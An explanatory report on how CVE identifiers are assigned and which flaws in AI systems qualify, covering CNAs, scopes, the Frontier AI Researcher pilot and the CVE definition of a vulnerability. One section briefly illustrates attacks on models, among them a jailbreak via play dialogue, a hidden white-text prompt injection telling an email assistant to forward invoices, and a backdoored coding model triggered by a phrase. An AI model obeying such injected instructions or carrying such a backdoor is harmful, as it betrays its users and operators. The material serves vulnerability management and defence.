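# CVE identifiers for AI vulnerabilities: who assigns them, how to request one, and which model flaws qualify

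## What a CVE identifier does, and the parts of an AI system

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, or CVE ID, is the public name of one security flaw in a software or hardware product. For instance, CVE-2026-33017 names a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. MITRE, a non-profit US research company, runs the CVE Program, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is its only sponsor. The CVE list held about 327,000 entries in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that 2026 alone had brought more than 100,000 entries by mid-November.

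Several hundred organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), assign CVE IDs, each within an agreed scope. Every published ID has a CVE Record, a short public entry that gives the affected product, the type of flaw, a description and at least one public reference. The CVE list includes AI products, but it is less clear how much of what goes wrong in them it can cover.

### The naming problem

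In the late 1990s MITRE tried to merge the output of its security tools into one database but could not, because no two tools used the same names for flaws. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) gives the example of a 1991 flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. An outsider could guess the "handle" that identified a file and use it to reach the file without permission. One commercial database listed the flaw as "nfs-guess". A scanner (a program that probes machines for known flaws) called it "NFS file handle guessing check". CERT, which published security warnings, covered it with other flaws in an advisory titled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Somebody had to read the descriptions and know the subject to tell that all three referred to the same flaw.

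Counting flaws was no easier. The scanner had 13 probes for NFS problems, the commercial database returned 20 entries and a third source returned 4, and Mann and Christey could not tell how many flaws there were. Ten years later, in Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009), Christey recalled a tool whose makers said it checked for 400 vulnerabilities. He said it covered about as many distinct problems as a rival advertised as checking for 200.

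Mann and Christey proposed a deliberately minimal shared list, with only a unique name for each flaw and enough description to tell it from the others. The list would serve as a "logical bridge" between databases, whose maintainers could still store whatever else they liked. It would also reduce the number of mappings needed to link many databases. Linking *n* databases directly takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 mappings, so ten databases need 45, whereas linking each of them to a common list takes ten. Mann and Christey left out even the affected operating system because they doubted that the field could agree on how to record it.

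They had to decide how finely to divide flaws. They wanted entries more specific than "buffer overflow", which is a whole class of mistakes, but more general than each individual fault in each piece of software. For a first attempt, they proposed using the same level of detail as existing tools. They expected to get some of the divisions wrong, and pointed out that zoologists once counted the grizzly and the Kodiak bear as separate species but now count them as one.

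According to the CVE Program's *History*, the two presented the idea at a workshop in January 1999, and the public list opened that September with 321 entries. By the end of 2000, 29 organisations had declared 43 products compatible with the list.

For example, CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) warned of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, before any technical details were public. The advisory gave little more than two CVE IDs, their severity scores and the hour of the coming release. When the fix came out on 21 October 2026, The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) listed one of those IDs, CVE-2026-109618, next to the project's own advisory number and named the four repaired versions of PHP. An administrator who had noted the ID from the warning could match it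 to the patch and later look for it in a scanner's results.

### One record, field by field

The Langflow flaw is a good example because its CVE record is complete. The table is based on the CVE Program's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026).

| Field | Entry for CVE-2026-33017 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| State | Published | Tells readers that the ID is live |
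| Assigner | GitHub | Identifies the CNA responsible for the record |
| Dates | Reserved 17 March 2026, published 20 March, updated 21 May | Gives the record's history |
| Affected product | Langflow, versions before 1.9.0 | Lets users check their own copy |
| Description | A web address that anyone may call without logging in accepts the caller's own workflow data and runs any Python code inside it | Distinguishes this flaw from similar ones |
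| Type of flaw | Code injection, "eval" injection, missing authentication | Sorts the flaw with others of its kind |
| Severity | 9.3 out of 10, "critical" | Gives GitHub's estimate of how bad it is |
| References | Advisories and the code change that repaired it | Supports the record's content |
| Added by CISA | Attackers are using it; on CISA's exploited list since 25 March | Adds facts that came after publication |

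The year in a CVE ID is only a loose guide to a flaw's age. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), it can be the year the flaw became public, the record was published or the CNA reserved the ID. A bug that has been in a product for a decade can therefore have a 2026 ID.

Each CVE ID identifies a single flaw, so one product can have several. Langflow already had an ID from the year before. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) describes a code injection flaw at a different web address in Langflow versions before 1.3.0. A different CNA, the security firm VulnCheck, assigned that ID. The two flaws are similar, but the 2026 description explains why they are distinct. The fix for the earlier flaw required a login at the affected address, while the other address is public by design and its flaw is that it accepts code from users who haven't logged in.

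*Vulnerability Status*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), defines three states that a CVE record can pass through. "Reserved" means a CNA or researcher has set the ID aside but the details are not yet public. "Published" means the CNA has filled in the record and released it. "Rejected" means nobody should use the ID, perhaps because it duplicates another or because the CNA has concluded that there was no vulnerability. Rejected IDs stay on the list so that someone who finds one in an old advisory can learn that it is void. Rijo (2026), in *CVE*, cites 1,787 rejections for 2025, or 3.58%. Advisories sometimes use an ID whose record has not yet been published, and the CVE Program asks people to report these IDs as "Reserved But Public".

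"Disputed" is a tag on a published record, not a fourth state. The record stays up, with an explanation of the disagreement. According to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the program's podcast, We Speak CVE, the tag can be temporary or indefinite, so a flaw's ID can stay live for years while the supplier denies that its product has the flaw.

### What an ID leaves out

Four other systems turn up around CVE IDs, and it is easy to confuse them with the ID itself.

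- CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists types of mistake. CWE-306 is missing authentication in any product whatever, and both Langflow records cite it.
- CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, turns facts about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a password, into a severity score from 0 to 10.
- The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs, takes its records from the CVE List and adds scores, CWE types and machine-readable product names to some of them.
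- CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists the CVE IDs for which there is evidence of real attacks.

NIST used to aim to add NVD data to every CVE record. Since April 2026, it has done so automatically only for flaws that are on CISA's exploited list, in software that the federal government uses, or in software that a US executive order classes as critical (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also no longer routinely gives its own severity score when the CNA has already given one (The Hacker News, 2026). The information that the CNA provides therefore matters more than it used to.

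These bodies can publish conflicting information under the same ID. GCVE (2026), a public database that collects others' information about each ID, lists two scores for the Langflow flaw, 9.3 from GitHub and 9.8 from the NVD, based on different versions of CVSS. More awkwardly, the two also disagree about which versions of Langflow are vulnerable. GitHub lists every version before 1.9.0, while the NVD lists only those before 1.8.2, so a company running 1.8.2 is vulnerable according to GitHub but not according to the NVD. The ID doesn't show which is right, only that both entries concern the same flaw. Mann and Christey had asked for a link between databases "and nothing more".

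A CVE ID does not measure how dangerous a flaw is. The CVE Program does not even require a record to include a severity score. On 21 October 2026, CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities held 1,754 entries, according to Rijo's figure from the agency's data, or roughly half of one percent of the more than 300,000 on the CVE List. CISA can list only the attacks it has evidence of, so the true share is presumably higher, but most flaws with an ID have no known victim. Abdullahi therefore wants security teams to set their patching order by evidence of exploitation, how exposed their own systems are, and what a breach would cost the business. A flaw that has no ID because nobody requested one can do just as much damage.

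### Four layers of an AI system

"A flaw in an AI system" can mean a bug in a web form or a behavior that a model learned in training. Dividing the system into four layers helps distinguish the two.

The trained weights are the bottom layer. They are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Some providers publish their weights as files anyone can download, and others keep them on their own machines. No programmer wrote the weights, so they contain no faulty line of code to correct. A model-level flaw, which is a flaw in the behaviour a model learned, belongs to this layer.

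The next part is the software that loads and runs the weights, such as PyTorch or the model server vLLM. This is ordinary code, with version numbers and bugs. For example, some older formats for weights files can contain commands, and a program that opens such a file without safeguards will run whatever an attacker has put there. The attack doesn't involve the model's learned behaviour, even though it is delivered in a model file.

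The third layer is the application or agent on top, such as a customer-service chatbot or an assistant that reads email and acts on it. The application gives the model instructions and documents, and its code determines what actions the model's output can trigger. Langflow belongs to this layer, and its 2026 flaw would be just as serious whichever model its users had connected.

These parts may run inside a hosted service, which is the provider's website or programming interface with its accounts, logs and filters. Customers install nothing, so the provider can swap the weights or tighten a filter overnight, and customers may have no version number to show that anything changed. CVE records can cover hosted products, and the rules prescribe the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" for records whose known products are all available only as hosted services.

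### Five kinds of attack on a model

A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a model to do what its provider trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a model refuses to give instructions for making a poison, but writes them out when the user asks for them as dialogue in a play. The weakness is in the weights, where training should have produced a refusal, and in any filter that the hosted service runs as a backup.

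In a *prompt injection* attack, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will process, and the model follows them against the interest of its user or operator. Suppose an email assistant is summarising an inbox, and one message contains an instruction in white text to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the model has failed to separate content from commands, and the application has let it send mail without anyone's approval. The application's failure looks much more like a conventional bug than the model's does.

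An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. The change is often so slight that a person would not notice or care. A few stickers on a stop sign can lead an image classifier to label it a speed limit sign, an error that comes from the model's weights.

In *training-data extraction*, an attacker gets a model to reproduce text it memorised in training. For example, a model given the opening lines of an old contact list might continue with a real person's phone number. The memorised text is in the weights too, although a hosted service can try to filter it from the model's output.

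A *poisoned* or *backdoored model* is one whose training data or weights somebody has tampered with, so that it behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound programs but insert a security hole when a certain phrase appears in the comments. A backdoor is easier to pin down than a jailbreak because it was introduced by a particular act and is contained in a particular weights file.

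CVE handles flaws like Langflow's well. That flaw was one mistake in one program, it affected a known range of versions, and a code change removed it. Most of these five attacks lack some part of that description. A provider can train a model to refuse the poison recipe when the request is for a play, then find that the model still gives it in a bedtime story. It is then hard to tell whether the model has one flaw or two, or whether anybody has fixed anything. The NFS count in 1999 might have been 13, 20 or 4, but everyone agreed that there were flaws to count, and even that is in doubt for a jailbreak. Mann and Christey's list became a catalogue of discrete, fixable flaws in versioned products. Some flaws in AI systems are not obviously discrete, fixable or tied to any version, which leaves open the question of which ones can still have a CVE ID.

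## Who may assign identifiers: CVE Numbering Authorities and their scopes

Whether a flaw gets a CVE ID depends first on who has the right to assign one. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the IDs, each within its own scope. OpenAI assigns them for flaws in ChatGPT. For a flaw in an open-source library, the CNA may be the library's maintainers, a security company that found the flaw or, if nobody else covers the library, MITRE.

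The number of CNAs has grown quickly. HiddenLayer (2023), which sells security products for AI models, counted over 300 when it joined in December 2023. The program announced a total of 502 at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported more than 530 that August.

Many CNAs are suppliers, the program's word for whoever makes or maintains a product. The CVE Program's rules also give these examples:

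- open-source projects and foundations
- service providers
- vulnerability researchers
- national incident response teams
- coordinators, who pass reports between finders and makers
- vulnerability databases
- companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws

One organisation can have more than one of these roles. An AI company might act as a supplier when it assigns identifiers to flaws in its own chatbot, and as a researcher when it assigns them to flaws that its models find in other people's code. Some news coverage has confused the two roles.

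### Who oversees whom

| Body | Who | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| CVE Board | People from companies and US agencies, and some independents | Approves the rules, grants exceptions, has the last word on scope disputes, can revoke CNA status |
| Secretariat | MITRE | Gives final approval to scopes, keeps a record of exceptions |
| Top-Level Roots | MITRE and CISA | Oversee the Roots and CNAs beneath them |
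| Roots | ENISA, for example | Recruit and manage CNAs, can have another CNA number a flaw |
| CNAs | More than 530 organisations | Assign IDs and publish records within their scopes |
| CNAs of last resort (CNA-LRs) | MITRE, for example | Assign when no other CNA covers the product, or when a Root directs them to |

MITRE fills three of these roles. Its CNA of last resort belongs to the part of the hierarchy that MITRE heads as a Top-Level Root, according to that CNA's site. CNAs of last resort follow the same rules as other CNAs, but when short of staff they may reduce their work, for example by not notifying a supplier that isn't a CNA.

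ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, became the Root for European organisations in November 2025. ENISA describes the job as recruiting, training and supporting CNAs and helping to ensure they follow the program's rules. It oversees 20 CNAs, eight of which moved from MITRE, and MITRE remains above it in the program's hierarchy.

CNAs assign IDs on their own judgment, and the bodies above them step in only in particular situations:

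- If the CNA with the first claim won't number a publicly known flaw, or doesn't answer, a Root decides whether it is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must direct another CNA to assign the ID.
- If a CNA makes an ID public but hasn't published the record 72 hours later, its Root can have a CNA of last resort publish one.
- If a CNA numbered a flaw that fitted another CNA's scope better, the Root should transfer the record.
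- If a record contains a critical error and its CNA hasn't corrected it, a Top-Level Root can, in urgent cases, ask the Secretariat to do so.

A Root can also add rules for the CNAs beneath it if its Top-Level Root approves and the additions don't conflict with the main rules. Only the Board can exempt a CNA from a rule or change the rules for everyone. Rule changes never apply to existing IDs, so a future rule excluding some kind of AI flaw would not remove records already on the list.

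The Board's membership therefore matters for AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 August list members from CISA, NIST and MITRE, and from companies including Microsoft, GitHub, Red Hat, Broadcom and Panasonic. None is listed as affiliated with OpenAI or Anthropic. Lindsey Cerkovnik, a Board member who runs vulnerability response at CISA, told GovExec (2026) that the program may need leaders with AI expertise, and that narrow rules about who can serve on CVE boards could make them harder to recruit.

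### How a scope definition works

A scope definition is the published statement of which vulnerabilities a CNA may assign CVE IDs to. An organisation writes one when joining the program as a CNA. Its Root or Top-Level Root must approve the text, the Secretariat reviews it and gives final approval, and the program then publishes it in its List of Partners. Later changes go through the same steps.

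Suppliers usually define their scope by product. The rules recommend fairly broad wording, such as "Supplier X's products only", so that the definition doesn't go out of date with every release. A provider whose scope is "all our products", for example, doesn't need new approval each time it releases a model. A supplier may list particular products or exclude some, but it can't publish a list of exclusions alone. It should revise the definition after a merger or when it launches a product line that the definition doesn't cover.

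Research CNAs define their scope by who found the flaw, and exclude whatever another CNA already covers. In an announcement of new members, the CVE Program gave the scope of VulnCheck, which assigned the identifier for the 2025 Langflow flaw, as vulnerabilities "discovered by, or reported to, VulnCheck that are not in another CNA's scope". The same announcement introduced Halborn, whose scope is defined by subject area and covers certain blockchain products and their infrastructure, again only where no other CNA covers them. Some companies cover both their own products and flaws they find elsewhere. An older copy of the CVE Program's partner list gives the security firm Check Point's scope as one of its own product lines, plus anything it discovers that is outside other CNAs' scopes.

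A supplier's scope covers a flaw in its product no matter who finds it, while a research CNA's scope shrinks whenever a supplier joins the program. For example, a security firm might assign CVE IDs to the flaws it finds in a small company's AI agent. Once that company becomes a CNA for its own products, the firm must report any further flaws to the company instead.

Scopes still overlap. Two research CNAs may find the same flaw in the same uncovered library, or several suppliers may ship products that contain it. Under the rules, the CNAs that know of the flaw should agree among themselves on who assigns the ID. If they can't, the lowest-level body that oversees all of them decides. For two CNAs under ENISA, that is ENISA. If one were instead directly under MITRE, MITRE would decide. If they had different Top-Level Roots, the Council of Roots would decide.

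A separate rule covers flaws in components, which matters for AI because AI products are usually built on other people's software. A supplier CNA that learns of a flaw in a library it uses must notify the library's supplier and, if that supplier is a CNA, let it assign the ID first. For example, a chatbot company that found a bug in the open-source server that runs its model couldn't simply assign the bug an ID as a flaw in the chatbot. CNAs should also ask each requester whether another CNA has already received the same request, since two CNAs might otherwise assign separate IDs to the same flaw.

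### What a CNA must do, and how it can lose its status

Every CNA must have a public contact for CVE requests, which the program publishes in the List of Partners, and must answer requests within its scope "in a timely manner". The rules don't specify a number of days, but CNAs should publish their own expected response times. A CNA must also give its Root a private contact with an email address and a phone number, and automated replies from that contact don't count as timely.

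A CNA must publish a policy explaining how it assigns IDs and how this fits with its handling of vulnerability reports. The program doesn't prescribe that handling, so one CNA may give a supplier 90 days to repair a flaw and another 30. But a CNA's policy can't exempt it from the program's rules. A CNA must also accept ID requests through at least one channel whose terms and conditions don't interfere with assigning the ID or publishing the record. Otherwise, it loses its first claim on the flaw, and the requester can go to another CNA. This could matter to someone who can report a flaw in an AI service only through a bounty platform that demands secrecy.

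Once a CNA has made an ID public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72 hours. It must give the ID to whoever reported the flaw. Supplier CNAs must also have a page for their security advisories that anyone can read without registering or logging in.

A CNA that breaks the rules seriously or repeatedly faces a review by its Root, which must tell the CNA what it did wrong. The CVE Board may then revoke the CNA's status but doesn't have to, and it seems to prefer persuasion. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 5 August describe a CNA that had been grouping several vulnerabilities into one record because volumes were rising and grouping was more efficient. Participants worried that the practice would disrupt security tools that need each flaw to be separately identifiable. They discussed adding explanatory information to the records and consulting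 other CNAs, and the minutes don't mention any penalty.

### AI companies with CNA status

The table gives the scopes of four AI and AI security companies. OpenAI's scope comes from its assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025), HiddenLayer's from its 2023 announcement, and Anthropic's from *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). AISLE, which uses AI to find and repair flaws, announced its first scope in July (AISLE, 2026) and a wider one in August (AISLE, 2026).

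| Company | Date | Scope | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer | Joined December 2023 | Its own products, and "third-party software that does not fall under the scope of another CNA" | Supplier and research |
| OpenAI | Policy dated 20 November 2025 | "vulnerabilities in our products and services" | Supplier |
| AISLE | Announced 22 July 2026, widened 26 August | At first its own products, then also "vulnerabilities discovered in third-party software not covered by another CNA's scope" | Supplier, then research too |
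| Anthropic | Joined 28 July 2026 | "software, services, and open-source projects they develop, maintain, or distribute" | Supplier |

A broad scope doesn't mean that a company will number everything inside it. OpenAI's policy, for example, leaves out jailbreaks.

AISLE's two announcements show how much the wording of a scope matters. The company had reported hundreds of flaws in open-source projects such as OpenSSL and Linux, but its July scope covered only its own products, so it had to leave numbering those flaws to other CNAs. Since August it has been able to number some of them itself. Under its *CNA Disclosure Policy* (2026), AISLE contacts the supplier a week after finding a flaw and normally waits until 90 days after discovery to publish. If the supplier is a CNA, AISLE lets it assign the ID. For other flaws outside its scope, AISLE requests an ID from the CNA that covers them or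 from a CNA of last resort.

Anthropic's designation, as Callahan reports it, covers Anthropic only as a supplier of its own products. It would let Anthropic assign a CVE identifier to a flaw in Claude's desktop application, but not to the flaws that its models found in FreeBSD, OpenBSD and FFmpeg. Callahan cites those flaws and treats the designation as a sign that AI companies have become the main source of vulnerability discoveries. To assign identifiers to flaws in other people's software, Anthropic needs the separate research role described below.

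Several other CNAs matter for AI products, including Microsoft and GitHub. Much open-source AI software gets its IDs from GitHub, as Langflow did for its 2026 flaw. GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE IDs in 2026 by early August, and Madison Ficorilli of GitHub told Cybersecurity Dive that she believed this was an annual record for any CNA. Google and NVIDIA have been CNAs for years, mainly as makers of conventional software and hardware. The CSAI Foundation, an AI security body linked to the Cloud Security Alliance, announced its authorisation through MITRE in April 2026.

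Anyone reporting a flaw in a product from another provider, such as the model-sharing site Hugging Face, should search the List of Partners for the provider's name and then for other CNAs whose scopes mention it. The list is worth checking again before each request because scopes can change, as AISLE's did within five weeks.

### The Frontier AI Researcher pilot

Companies that build the most capable AI models are finding very large numbers of flaws in other people's software. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, who had patched 629 of them, as far as it knew. Its findings had led to 230 CVE records. Its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, far more than people could check. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those.

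In summer 2026 the CVE Program began a six-month trial, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. It is due to end with a formal review of its results, risks and workload, after which the program may continue, change or drop it. OpenAI and Anthropic have joined, with what Cybersecurity Dive called temporary CNA status. OpenAI already had separate authority to assign identifiers for flaws in its own products.

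The pilot covers flaws that AI companies find in other people's software, not flaws in their own models, so someone who finds a jailbreak in Claude or ChatGPT has no new route to a CVE ID. Participants must contact the supplier and defer to supplier CNAs, which makes sense only if somebody else makes the product. Cerkovnik also described the pilot to GovExec as a way for companies to assign CVE IDs to flaws they find using their own models. One sentence in the pilot document could suggest otherwise, because it refers to research on "frontier labs' products and applications".

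Before assigning an ID, a participant must make three checks:

1. **Is the supplier a CNA, or does another CNA's entry in the List of Partners name it?** If so, the participant must not assign an ID. In the older partner list, for instance, the German organisation CERT@VDE covers the products of Miele and Festo. If that entry still stands, a lab whose model found a flaw in a Miele product would have to leave the ID to CERT@VDE.
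2. **Does the product's security policy name a different CNA?** The participant must then work with that CNA, unless restrictive terms and conditions make this impossible.
3. **Has the supplier had a chance to choose a CNA?** The participant must tell the supplier that it may use any CNA it likes. If the supplier isn't a CNA itself and no CNA has assigned an ID and published a record after 72 hours, the participant can do so.

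Participants must keep avoidable exposure of unpatched flaws to a minimum, in addition to following the 72-hour rule, which alone would let a large AI company publish a flaw three days after telling a volunteer about it. Their own policies normally allow more time. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 90-day deadline for flaws it reports before 1 January 2027. For flaws reported from that date, Anthropic aims to share details within 30 days if they are critical or high-severity and 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a patch comes out.

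A human must validate each finding, and the participant must provide reproducible evidence, the type of weakness and the affected versions. The participant should also propose a fix where it can, unless the maintainer doesn't want one. It must not assign an ID if an attack would work only in a setup that the supplier doesn't support, or if the flaw has no practical security relevance. Human validation could slow the process considerably. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside firm's review, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives.

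At its 5 August meeting, the Board tried to play down the pilot's novelty, with members describing it as a limited way to bring in and evaluate organisations that might produce many findings. The pilot sets extra expectations for participants and leaves the rules for other CNAs unchanged. Feedback is collected in a public-style issue tracker on GitHub, and the program will use it to evaluate the participants. Two weeks later, the Board discussed how outsiders had perceived the pilot's purpose and terminology, and agreed to set up a small group to look at scope, duplicate findings and credit. The August minutes include no results. Anthropic's totals don't measure the pilot's results either, because they go back to November 2025 and include records that other CNAs assigned. If the six months began around August, the review will come in early 2027.

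AI companies also keep separate policies for reporting flaws they find in other organizations' software and for receiving reports about their own products. Anthropic's policy for flaws that Claude discovers generally doesn't cover outside researchers' reports about Anthropic's products, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) applies only to third-party software. A researcher who has found a flaw in either company's product needs the policy for incoming reports.

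### The supplier as first judge

Under the right of first refusal, the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, gets the first chance to assign. The supplier therefore decides first whether its own product has a security flaw, and it has some reason to decide that it doesn't. Customers read CVE records, and a long list of them can look bad next to a competitor's short one, even if the competitor has simply been less open. The supplier also writes the record, so it chooses how to describe the flaw.

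The arrangement has advantages because the supplier knows the product, and often nobody else can say which versions contain a flaw or whether an attacker could reach it. Daniel Larson of CISA explained at a forum in July 2026 that even the CNAs of last resort rely on that knowledge, according to notes from the CVE Program (2026). The supplier's knowledge matters more now that AI tools write many of the reports. Ficorilli said that inaccurate reports had become harder to recognise as the tools improved, so an outsider who assigned identifiers whenever a report seemed convincing would probably add many errors to the list.

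A supplier can also prepare the fix, the advisory and the CVE ID together, so that customers learn about the flaw on the day the fix is available. If an outsider publishes first, attackers may read the description before a patch exists.

A central office also couldn't examine every report about every product. CISA's team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time in August. The current system spreads the work over more than 530 organisations, but Katie Noble, a Board member from Intel, said that month that she didn't think the program could keep up. Larson warned that overloaded suppliers may fail to check findings in time, and then everyone who depends on their answer has to wait.

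Giving the first decision to someone else wouldn't remove the conflict of interest either. A research CNA may be as eager to find a vulnerability as a supplier is to deny one, because security companies gain publicity from the flaws they find. AISLE, for example, publishes its advisories at a web address that ends in "wall-of-fame". Some open-source maintainers also complain that outsiders can assign IDs to flaws in their software with no consequences if they get it wrong.

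There is therefore a fairly strong case for letting suppliers decide first, but not for making their decision final, and the rules don't make it final. Other CNAs should accept a supplier's decision that a vulnerability exists, but no equivalent rule applies when the supplier decides that none exists. A refusal can be taken to a Root or formally disputed. How much protection this gives depends on whether Roots are willing and able to contradict a company that knows its product better than they do.

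A supplier's denial of a flaw is harder to check for AI services than for most software. If people can download the program, a Root can ask another expert to test a copy. With a hosted model, outsiders can test only its outputs, which may have changed since the report came in. A Root that wanted to overrule the provider might have to ask the provider for the evidence.

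## What the CVE rules count as a vulnerability

The same few pages of rules apply to a supplier judging a report about its own product and to a Root reviewing that judgment. In these rules, MUST means mandatory, SHOULD means recommended, and MAY leaves the choice to the CNA. CNAs must follow the section on recognising vulnerabilities, but nearly every rule in it is a SHOULD or a MAY, so a CNA with a good reason can depart from most of them. Anyone who disagrees can dispute the outcome.

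An earlier edition of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* gave even less direction. It adopted no strict definition of a vulnerability and mostly left each CNA to decide what counted as one. Its appendix described a vulnerability in general terms as a weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)", which suppliers usually repair by changing code, but CNAs didn't have to use that description. A model's weights would have fitted it badly, whereas the current definition doesn't mention code.

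### The definition, phrase by phrase

The CVE rules define a vulnerability in two parts. The first describes "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that someone can exploit, with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The second describes any set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

A weakness is a type of mistake, and an instance is one occurrence of it. Storing passwords unencrypted is a weakness, so it belongs in CWE, the list of mistake types. Only an instance, such as unencrypted password storage in a particular accounting program, can have a CVE ID. The words "one or more" allow for flaws that combine several mistakes, as Langflow's did.

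The weakness has to be in the product itself, not in how one customer has set it up. Suppose a hospital's administrator turns off the password check on a database, ignoring a warning in the manual. Anyone can now read the patients' records, but the database software has no vulnerability. Under rule 4.1.3.5, CNAs should not count a well-documented change to the normal settings as a vulnerability if an authorised user made it.

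To count as a vulnerability, a flaw must make an attack possible, but nobody needs to have carried one out. MITRE's glossary of weakness terms describes an attacker as someone trying to reach behaviours or resources outside the area the product intends for them. A photo editor has a vulnerability if opening a stranger's picture lets the stranger run commands on the owner's computer. If it corrupts the owner's pictures whenever the owner rotates them, that is a bug but not a vulnerability, because no attacker is involved.

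The operational rules use the terms confidentiality, integrity and availability without defining them. Confidentiality fails when someone reads another person's messages, integrity when they change the prices in a shop's database, and availability when they crash the shop's server. Many kinds of harm fall outside all three. A navigation app that sends drivers down a closed road and a tax program that uses last year's rates both fail their users, but neither mistake gives an attacker anything. A plain flood of traffic can affect availability, but under rule 4.1.5 CNAs should not treat it as a vulnerability. They may treat a lack of common defences against floods as one.

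A security policy determines who may do what. It is explicit if, for example, a program's manual lets only administrators delete accounts. It is implicit if, for example, everyone assumed that one customer can't read another's invoices, so nobody wrote it down. CERT/CC, which published the NFS advisory that Mann and Christey discussed, uses the same wording about policy in its guide page *Vulnerability*. The page lists software defects, design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment among the causes of vulnerabilities. A program can therefore have a vulnerability even if it works exactly as its programmers intended.

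Whether something counts as a vulnerability can also depend on what the supplier promises. The theft of a laptop doesn't in itself reveal a vulnerability, but if the laptop is supposed to erase its data after several failed logins and the thief can bypass that feature, CNAs should decide that it has one (rule 4.1.4.1).

The semicolon in the definition leaves some doubt about whether a flaw must satisfy both halves. Rule 4.1.2 suggests that breaking a security policy is enough, since its examples of a security impact are more access for an attacker, less availability for the target, "or another violation of security policy". If so, many disagreements depend on what a product's policy was, which is awkward when the policy is implicit and the supplier is the one describing it.

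### Rules for harder cases

Five of the rules on recognising vulnerabilities matter most for AI products. All five were written with ordinary software in mind, and none mentions AI.

Under rule 4.1.2, CNAs should not count behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact, even if it looks strange. For example, a hidden menu does not qualify if every command in it was already available to the user who found it. Staff at the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for software in the Erlang family of programming languages, apply this idea using a checklist. They ask whether an attacker gains something they shouldn't have, and whether the attack works in a normal, supported setup.

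**Insecure defaults (4.1.3).** The CVE Program's 2025 rules covered insecure default settings in one sentence, which said that CNAs should count them as vulnerabilities. In *Vulnerability determination for insecure default configurations* on GitHub, zmanion recorded the objection that people disagree about what is "insecure" and that their views change. Suppliers might also make poor design choices to avoid a CVE ID. One of the program's working groups had repeatedly discussed an "element of surprise", meaning that a default is less likely to be a vulnerability if it is well known, clearly documented and consistent over time than if it surprises users.

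The Board adopted much of this in version 4.2.0. CNAs must now make reasonable efforts to understand a product's defaults. They should count settings as vulnerabilities if they produce surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, or if they let an attacker exploit the product directly. They may decide that a consistently well-documented and widely known default is not a vulnerability. The optional wording in zmanion's draft was firmer, using SHOULD NOT where the final rule uses MAY.

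These recommendations can conflict. CIRCL's *CWE-1188*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes a 2022 record for the database program Apache CouchDB. An attacker could become an administrator of a default installation without logging in, although the documentation had always recommended ways to secure it, including a firewall. The flaw got an ID, and it probably would under the new rule too, since the default allowed direct exploitation. GCVE's *Initialization of a Resource with an Insecure Default* lists a similar flaw in PraisonAI, a tool for building AI agents, which generated web servers with authentication switched off.

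**Getting past imperfect detection (4.1.6).** No spam filter catches everything, so a message that gets through doesn't prove that the filter has a vulnerability. Under the 2025 wording, CNAs should not count "detection bypass attacks" as vulnerabilities unless, for example, the product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. Since August 2026, they should not count the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" unless, for example, the technique is "fundamentally ineffective" or its implementation has a specific vulnerability.

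The new wording differs from the old in three ways:

- It also covers exploit mitigations, which make a flaw harder to use without removing it. An example is loading a program at an unpredictable place in memory.
- It applies only to techniques that are inherently imperfect. A password check is supposed to be exact, so getting past one is still a vulnerability.
- The supplier's explicit claim is no longer the example of an exception. A CNA could still give weight to a broken claim, because the new exceptions are only examples too.

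CIRCL's *CVE-2025-1716* (2025) describes a flaw that would fit the new exception well. Picklescan scans AI model files for dangerous commands. Before version 0.0.21, its list of unsafe commands left out pip, Python's package installer, so an attacker could make a model file that passed the scan and then installed malicious software. This was a specific gap that the maintainer could close.

The flaw in GCVE's *CVE-2025-62002* (2025) is a more borderline case. BullWall's product detects ransomware by counting changed files. If the customer has set the threshold at several files, a logged-in attacker can encrypt one large file without triggering it. That is arguably how any threshold works. To justify the same ID today, a CNA would probably have to argue that counting files is fundamentally ineffective or that BullWall had done it badly. The rule matters for AI because many providers surround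 their models with filters that nobody expects to be perfect.

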